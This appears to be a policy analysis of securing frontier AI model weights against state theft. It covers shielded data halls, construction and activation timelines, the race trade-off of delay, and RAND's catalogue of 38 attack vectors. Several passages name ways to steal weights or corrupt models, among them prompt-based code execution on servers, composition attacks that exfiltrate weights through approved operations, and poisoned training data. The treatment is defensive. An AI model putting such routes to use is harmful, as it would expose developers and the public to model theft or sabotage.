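A company can fairly easily add a better camera to a working data center, but a metal shield is much harder to add because it has to go under the racks, behind the equipment on the walls and around every pipe and cable. Technicians would have to shut down the machines, drain the cooling system and disconnect much of the installed equipment. If the hall already held protected models, the builders would also need vetting or escorts. Inspectors would have to open finished walls to look for hidden devices if the original construction crew had worked unsupervised.

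Dunton says that operators often spend six to 12 months or more reviewing and testing a new security product before they approve it. A company that wants an unfamiliar type of sensor in a 16-month project therefore has to choose it around groundbreaking.

The SL5 draft starts with measures like shielding because they "cannot be retrofitted on short notice", as Thiergart and colleagues put it. A company could build a shielded hall now, use it with ordinary staff and entry rules, and search it again before activating full protection.

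The task force wants companies to start now because its target of 2028 or 2029 leaves little time. Activation may take six months, so to have SL5 in operation at the start of 2029, a company would have to begin activation in mid-2028, in a finished hall. If construction took 16 months and security work added 19 weeks, the company would have had to break ground in October 2026. If the site depended on the grid and took 30 months, plus the same security work, it would have had to start in August 2025. A target of the end of 2029 would give the company one more year in either case.

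The design of some of these halls is probably being settled now. Amazon had cleared land at New Carlisle for 14 more buildings by June 2026, and Epoch AI projects that they will open in March 2028. If Amazon and Anthropic want a shielded room in one of them, the architects need to know before the floor goes in. At the middle price of $750 per square foot, shielding a 60,000-square-foot room costs $45 million, compared with $2.25 billion for all 3 million square feet of the reference campus. The room may never be needed at SL5, but $45 million is a fairly cheap way to keep the option.

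### The race argument

Building schedules already affect which AI company has the most computing power. New Carlisle passed a gigawatt of total power in March 2026, according to Cleanview, when Abilene had about a fifth as much. Earlier that year, an OpenAI executive told employees that securing computing power sooner than Anthropic gave OpenAI "a real structural advantage".

A company that delays its campus for security may fall behind competitors that don't. But if it opens on time with weak security, a state may steal the model and wipe out its lead. Both losses can be measured in months. Suppose again that research advances in proportion to computing, and that a theft erases the company's whole lead over the thief. Waiting is then worthwhile if:

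**reduction in the risk of theft × lead in months > share of computing delayed × delay in months**

Suppose a company has a 12-month lead over a rival state. Security would cut the risk of theft during that time from 30% to 10% but delay all the company's computing by 4.4 months. Waiting for the security would save an average of 2.4 months of lead (20% of 12) and lose 4.4, so the company should open on time. If only the 1,389-rack core were late, waiting would lose just 0.9 months, and the company should wait.

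These probabilities are made up, because nobody knows the real ones. It is more useful to ask how much security would have to reduce the risk to be worth the delay:

| Lead over the thief | Whole campus late | Core late | Small enclave late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Never worth it | 29 percentage points | 3 points |
| 12 months | 37 points | 7 points | 0.7 points |
| 24 months | 18 points | 4 points | 0.4 points |

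The risk of falling behind rivals is therefore a strong reason not to delay a whole campus, but a weak reason not to delay an enclave. A company with several other campuses has even less reason to object, because the delay affects a smaller share of its computing. But even a short delay brings no security benefit if a state can steal the same weights from another site.

A company with a small lead gains the least from delaying to improve security, even though a close rival has the strongest reason to sabotage it. When the company weighs that delay, it leaves out harm to everyone else, such as what a hostile state might do with the model. A government would include that harm, so it should accept a longer delay than the company would.

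Each company's choice also depends on what the others do. Suppose five US companies have equally good models, and each has a 30% risk of theft without strong security and a 10% risk with it. If the risks are independent, the chance that the state steals at least one model is:

- **No company secured:** 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83%
- **One company secured:** 1 − 0.7⁴ × 0.9 = 78%
- **All five secured:** 1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%

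A company that waits alone bears the full delay and lowers the country's risk by only five points. If all five wait, they halve the risk and none loses ground to the others, but they all lose time to the foreign rival. If the country starts with a 12-month lead and all five companies delay by 4.4 months, it keeps an average of 4.5 months of that lead, compared with 2 months if nobody waits. If it starts with a three-month lead, the same delay would put it behind.

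### Changing the incentive

A common standard would address this problem most directly, because every company would face the same delay. IAPS proposes writing one in phases, starting with current best practice and later adding levels strong enough to stop state attackers. Governments could then refer to it in procurement and export rules, and companies could use it to show investors, insurers and customers how secure they are. If the standard stayed voluntary, a company could still gain time by ignoring it, so the race argument would still largely apply.

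**Procurement rules** are easier to introduce because the government only has to decide what it will buy. They would probably persuade a company to build a small secure site for government customers. They would do less to protect the training campus, unless the government also required security wherever the company made the model.

In 2025, Thiergart suggested cheaper power as one of the incentives to offer in return for security. In Carnegie's model, a 50% rise in electricity prices costs a 100-megawatt data center $221 million over its life. A 50% discount should save about as much, which scales to $2.2 billion for a gigawatt campus. That is slightly less than the cost of delaying the whole campus by 19 weeks. It is also a big subsidy for a profitable industry, and Phillips-Robins et al. argue against spending public money on electricity for data centers.

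Faster permits and grid connections seem like a better option because they would offset the delay that security causes. Phillips-Robins et al. propose a fast track for data centers that meet set criteria, such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades. They don't list security among the criteria, but a government could add it. Connecting a campus to the grid five months sooner would offset the middle estimate of the delay without a subsidy. However, other projects might wait longer if secure ones moved ahead of them in the queue.

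This incentive works only where approvals are slow. Texas approved the permit for Abilene's first gas plant in six days, according to Cleanview, so there was almost nothing to speed up. Thiergart also suggested exemptions from building regulations, which could save time in more places. But some of those regulations keep people safe in a fire, and good exits matter more in a shielded hall with interlocking doors than in most buildings.

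The government would also have to check that a company kept its side of the deal. If a campus received early power for promising a working perimeter, inspectors should test the perimeter before the utility turns on the full supply.

Public funding makes the most sense for work that every company could use. IAPS recommends that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, appoint program managers for AI hardware security and physical supply chains. It also suggests funding research through challenge prizes and small-business grants. Thiergart proposes funding testers from the intelligence agencies to attack the companies' defenses. A publicly funded test hall would also show how long it takes to install and test a shield, and those measured times could replace the least certain numbers in the schedule.

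### Late 2026

No such bargain between security and speed exists for SL5. Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft is voluntary, and NIST's preparatory draft doesn't cover buildings or staff. AI companies have at least helped with the technical work. The acknowledgments in the SL5 draft include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief, among others, with a note that the people named do not necessarily endorse all of it.

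The year's calls to pace frontier AI could make security easier to accept. If every company had to wait before training or using a much stronger model, companies could use the time to test shielding, search halls and move the model weights into an enclave. A three-month wait would cover about two-thirds of the middle estimate of the delay. The wait would have to apply to all companies, whether or not they had secured their sites. Competitors that privately agreed to slow down might break antitrust law, so a government rule would be safer.

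Pacing would not remove the race entirely. A limit on new models might leave companies free to build data centers as fast as before, and a foreign rival might ignore it. Slower progress would also make theft more rewarding, because a stolen model would take longer to become outdated. If US companies released a new generation once a year instead of every six months, a thief could have the best available model for up to twice as long. A government that wants to slow frontier AI development should therefore secure the existing weights before the slowdown begins, or at least use the extra time to do that first.

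## Is physical protection what holds back state-level security?

A company could hire the guards, shield the data halls and accept the delay, and still lose its model weights to a hacker who never comes near the site. How much physical protection achieves therefore depends on what other obstacles to state-level security remain.

A requirement is a binding constraint if it limits what a company can achieve, so that easing any other requirement would not help. Physical protection could be the binding constraint on SL5 in three senses:

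- **Cost:** it takes more money, or more lost output, than anything else.
- **Time:** it takes the longest to put in place.
- **Know-how:** nobody has yet shown how to do it.

A security requirement can be expensive without taking long to meet or needing know-how that doesn't exist yet. A guard force of 250, for example, would cost $50 million a year, but a company could hire it while the data halls are being built and wouldn't have to invent anything. A company can solve a cost problem by spending more and a time problem by starting earlier, but a gap in know-how may remain however much it spends.

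### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

RAND groups 38 attack vectors (ways to get at model weights) into nine categories. The counts in the table are RAND's. The last column is a judgment about a campus that nobody can enter without permission.

| Category | Vectors | Example | Would a perfect perimeter stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Exploiting a software flaw that nobody has reported | No |
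| Compromising credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee out of a password | No |
| Undermining access controls | 4 | Using a backdoor in the login system | No |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Finding a less secure copy of the weights | No |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Sending a prompt that makes the server run code | No |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Reading a machine's emissions | Partly |
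| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | Planting a small device | Mostly |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Tampering with equipment the company buys | No |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee | No |

Seven of the 38 vectors, or 18%, involve unauthorized physical access. A campus fence doesn't protect against all seven, because one is access to devices elsewhere, such as a laptop in a hotel room. Another three (reaching an isolated network, reading emissions and tapping lines) often need a person or an instrument near the machines or cables. The remaining 28 don't require an intruder at or near the site.

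The count is only a rough guide, because some vectors are far more likely to work than others. RAND asked experts to score how feasible each vector is for each class of attacker. The experts mostly agreed about hacking but differed widely on physical access, supply chains and recruited insiders. Eight of the vectors were probably feasible only for state-level attackers, so a company that plans for criminals may have no defense against them. Published cases are also a poor guide, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

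### Behind a perfect fence

Software flaws are the most obvious gap. RAND counts almost 30,000 critical vulnerabilities reported over a decade. OpenSSL, a widely used program for encrypting internet traffic, had 21 high-severity flaws in nine years, and states look for such flaws and keep them secret. Attackers can also get in through a computer far from the data center. The breach of LastPass, a password manager, began with an old flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer.

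Gates don't stop recruited insiders, who have valid badges. In Constantin's report, the head of the intelligence firm Strider says big technology companies are targets "in the same way" as countries. Searches at the door and the two-person rule make it harder for an employee to copy the weights onto a drive, but they do little to stop one who approves a malicious software update from his desk.

Compromised equipment arrives as an ordinary delivery with valid paperwork. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage gives the example of Natanz, a uranium enrichment plant that Iran took very serious steps to protect. Israel and the United States still sabotaged it with the Stuxnet attack, which reportedly cost about $1 billion, the budget RAND assumes for an OC5 operation.

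But poor physical security can undo the other defenses, so even a company that has spent years on its software needs to know who touches the machines. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer. Confidential computing doesn't yet withstand a well-equipped attacker with physical access to the server, and someone could replace the device that limits outgoing data.

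A simple calculation shows how the defenses depend on one another. If the three kinds of attack succeed or fail independently, then:

**chance of theft = 1 − (1 − hacking) × (1 − insiders and suppliers) × (1 − break-in)**

Physical protection is worth more to a company that has already reduced the risks from hacking, insiders and suppliers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has a 30% chance of success by hacking, 20% through insiders or suppliers and 20% by breaking in. Its overall chance is 55%, and a perfect perimeter would reduce this to 44%. If the company had already cut each of the first two risks to 3%, the overall chance would be 25%, and the same perimeter would reduce it to 6%. The pattern holds for any similar numbers.

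### Chips

No commercial accelerator yet has all the security features that Thiergart and colleagues want. One unsolved problem is what they call a composition attack, in which a hacker sends the weights out by combining approved operations that are each harmless alone.

Thiergart and colleagues describe two possible defenses. The chip could check that operations run only in an approved order, or the company could allow only larger blocks of code that it has verified in advance. The second defense needs no help from the chipmaker but may make more work for engineers. They list as an open question whether such methods are feasible for ordinary work such as training and fine-tuning.

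Chips also take a long time, because chipmakers can't add these features once the design is finished. If the design is finished three years before delivery, a company that wants the chips at the start of 2029 needed the features in it by the start of 2026. A hall with its own power plant takes about 20 months to build, plus six to activate full protection, so the company could break ground as late as autumn 2026 and meet the same date. AI companies can't easily hurry the chipmakers, because buyers have limited leverage over so few suppliers, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out.

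### Software

Nevo says leading AI companies can have up to billions of lines of code. His source is an article about Google's entire code repository, so the part that handles model weights must be much smaller. That part still includes operating systems, drivers and libraries from many outside suppliers, and a flaw in any of them might be enough to let an attacker in.

The usual answer is to reduce how much needs checking. At SL4, RAND wants the security-critical part to be small enough for people to review and test fully. Nevo also wants the NSA to share code-auditing methods with AI companies, and DARPA to develop tools that rewrite insecure software without changing what it does.

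AI may shrink this obstacle faster than the others, because AI models are good at finding and fixing flaws in code. But AI also helps attackers, and Nevo expects them to use new tools quickly, while defenders have to evaluate, approve and deploy theirs.

Monitoring doesn't fully make up for bad software. Conventional security tools monitor the traffic that enters and leaves a data center, but in a training cluster most of the traffic runs between the accelerators. The Foundation for American Innovation found that those connections have no points where a company could inspect the data, and that the volume may be too great for ordinary monitoring.

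### Suppliers and training data

RAND's SL5 list allows hardware only from the company itself or an extremely reliable source. No AI company can make all its own chips, switches and power supplies. The US government has programs that could help, but most are closed to ordinary businesses. A private company can use the Trusted Foundry program, which vets chip suppliers, only if it has a government contract. The NSA's best-certified encryption devices are also reserved for the government and its contractors. According to Nevo, the government has held back some anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive. Officials could therefore ease part of the supply problem by giving AI companies access to these programs and technologies.

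Training data is also part of the supply chain, and an attacker can hide text in it that makes a model misbehave. Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in a separate staging area until software has screened it and people have reviewed anything flagged. They consider today's detection methods insufficient against sophisticated attackers and think breakthroughs are necessary. Detection is the clearest gap in know-how, but it matters much more for preventing sabotage than theft.

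### Isolated networks

The technology for cutting a network off from the internet is well understood, but doing research on an isolated network is difficult. Engineers lose outside tools, wait for approvals and can't try out code alongside the weights. Some of RAND's experts also insisted that at most a few dozen people should have access to the weights, while others thought that limit unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

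Brundage says companies resist security measures because having fewer people on a problem usually slows progress, and in 2025 no company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. He thinks a measure that slowed research by 50% would be untenable, although most measures slow it far less.

An isolated network would be expensive even if it slowed work only slightly. The reference campus costs $8.5 billion a year, and hardening all of it with walls, guards and inspectors would add about $600 million in the middle case. If the campus's output is worth at least what it costs, losing 7% of that output to an isolated network would cost as much as all the hardening.

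Links between sites are another problem. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several encryption devices in a row. Faisal reports that on December 2 the NSA warned that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies pose a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems, which makes the question more pressing. The NSA says adversaries already collect encrypted data to decrypt later. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged everyone to switch as soon as possible to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

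The draft SL5 standard requires enclave traffic between buildings to run through alarmed conduit, even when it is encrypted. That rule looks more sensible after this warning, because a company that can't rely fully on encryption needs to keep attackers away from the cable.

### Eight layers

RAND asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that the failure of one doesn't expose the weights. If an attacker had an even chance of getting through each layer, they would get through two layers 25% of the time, four 6% and eight 0.4%.

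These odds assume that the layers are independent. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a single weakness, such as a bribed administrator who controls several systems, opens all eight. The attacker's overall chance is then more than 5%, however good each layer is. Eight products that run on the same operating system may amount to only one or two layers.

Physical barriers are useful here because they fail for different reasons than software does. A flaw in an encryption program doesn't open a steel door, unless the door's lock is on the same network. But a company can't build eight independent layers out of fences, locks and guards if one security manager controls them all.

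### Cost, time and know-how compared

This table applies the three senses to the main candidates. The figures for physical protection come from the middle cases for the reference campus, and the other entries are rough judgments.

| Requirement | Cost per year | Time | Know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | $180 million (graded layout) to $600 million (whole campus) | 20 months with on-site power, 34 on the grid | Mostly exists, but untested at this scale |
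| Tamper-resistant accelerators | Unknown, though buyers could share it | Several years | Partial |
| Trustworthy software | Unknown | Probably years, perhaps less with AI | Good for small programs |
| Trusted suppliers | $260 million if racks cost 5% more | Years | Good for inspecting parts, poor for screening data |
| Isolated research network | $850 million if output falls by 10% | Months, once the site exists | Good |

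Physical protection is probably not the most expensive requirement for a company that does most of its research on the campus, because slower research could easily cost more. It's probably not the slowest to meet either, because the chips take longer. It is also one of the better understood requirements. The main exception is radio shielding, which may never have been built for a hall that draws more than 100 megawatts.

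For a small site that only runs finished models, however, physical protection could be the slowest part of the project, and perhaps the most expensive. RAND's August 2026 design for such sites avoids most of the other obstacles by keeping the software fixed, restricting connections and doing no research there. The operator would use proven technology and rely on guards and shielding to make up for what today's chips lack.

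### Can anyone stop a top-priority state operation?

Some security specialists think SL5 is unattainable. They doubt that any set of measures would give a file in daily use even an 80% chance of escaping theft during two years of top-priority attacks. Many attacks would make that standard harder to meet. If attackers ran six independent operations over two years, each would have to have less than a 4% chance of success to keep the overall risk of theft below 20%.

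They also doubt that companies would adopt the measures. They argue that isolated networks and trusted suppliers are so inconvenient that managers would choose something cheaper and call it equivalent. This is the stronger of their two arguments, because it doesn't depend on guessing what spies can do. The draft SL5 standard would make the substitution easy, because it lets companies certify their own buildings.

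The best reply to the pessimists is that imperfect security is still worth having. A theft that takes three years instead of three months gives the thief an outdated model. A state also has a limited number of top teams, so a company that occupies one for years helps protect other targets. Some of the disagreement is testable. Nevo wants the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA to attack important AI systems every quarter, using unreported software flaws, break-ins and deception. If those teams kept getting in after several rounds of repairs, the pessimists would have much better evidence than they have now.

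Brundage accepts that security is hard and that protecting most training methods would cost too much, but he argues for protecting weights because they are large and almost nobody needs to handle them directly. A company can let people use a model through a narrow, well-understood channel, with strict limits on what passes through it. He points out that the organizations behind secure websites routinely protect keys whose theft could cost billions, even though billions of people depend on those keys every day.

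Weights are much harder to enclose than keys, so this would take better chips and shared designs for secure access. Brundage thinks governments should help pay for both. He would still have armed guards at the data center, and would let nobody near the chips unless several other people knew exactly what that person was doing. In his plan, physical protection is a backup in case the chips and software fail.

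His aim is to make stealing the weights much more expensive than recreating them. For a model that cost $2 billion to train, a thief would have to spend more than twice RAND's OC5 budget. Even that might not deter a state that lacks the chips or the time to train its own model.

The SL5 Task Force has a good argument for starting with buildings, but that argument is about the order of work and doesn't show that buildings are the main obstacle. Thiergart and colleagues also list hardware procurement and the growth of a company's security organization as slow. A company that finished its shielded hall but found no suitable chips would have spent a lot of money on the building and gained little protection against hackers.

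Not building the hall could be worse. If the chips and software arrived in 2029 and the company had only ordinary halls, it would need at least 20 more months before it could use them safely.

### What the companies say

No leading AI company appears to claim that it has reached SL4 or SL5. According to Faisal, Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, told the Financial Times that the two "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anthropic's August risk report excluded state attackers and sophisticated insiders from the scope of its current safeguards. The company acknowledged that its security was not good enough for models as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in 2025. It added that no other frontier developer's security was good enough either, and that it was investing heavily to reach that standard.

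Anthropic previously committed to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI. Anthropic now argues that some of its earlier commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because otherwise it might fall behind.

Anthropic's newer policy recommends that the industry meet SL4 and protect against insiders up to and including the chief executive, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Guards ultimately work for the chief executive and can do little to stop him, so this protection needs technical controls that no single person can override. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 keeps its recommendations for the industry separate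 from the company's own safety roadmap. SL4 therefore seems to be something Anthropic wants the whole industry to do, rather than something it has promised to do alone.

Anthropic's other stated obstacle is that one company may be unable to reach the higher levels alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial summary of the company's announcement, cites RAND's finding that strong protection against states is "currently not possible" and will require help from the national security community. But RAND wrote this in 2024 about SL5, not SL4, so the finding is a weak reason for stopping at SL3.

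Other companies have published less ambitious plans. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' frameworks and lists model weight security as a common element, but a policy on weights can set a low target. Nevo found that in their 2025 frameworks, Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties, and OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Google DeepMind has since revised its framework.

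Nevo blames competition and the fact that companies bear only part of the harm. If a foreign state plants a backdoor for use in a future war, the company's peacetime profits don't suffer. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that AI companies could do much more, and that the government should require them to.
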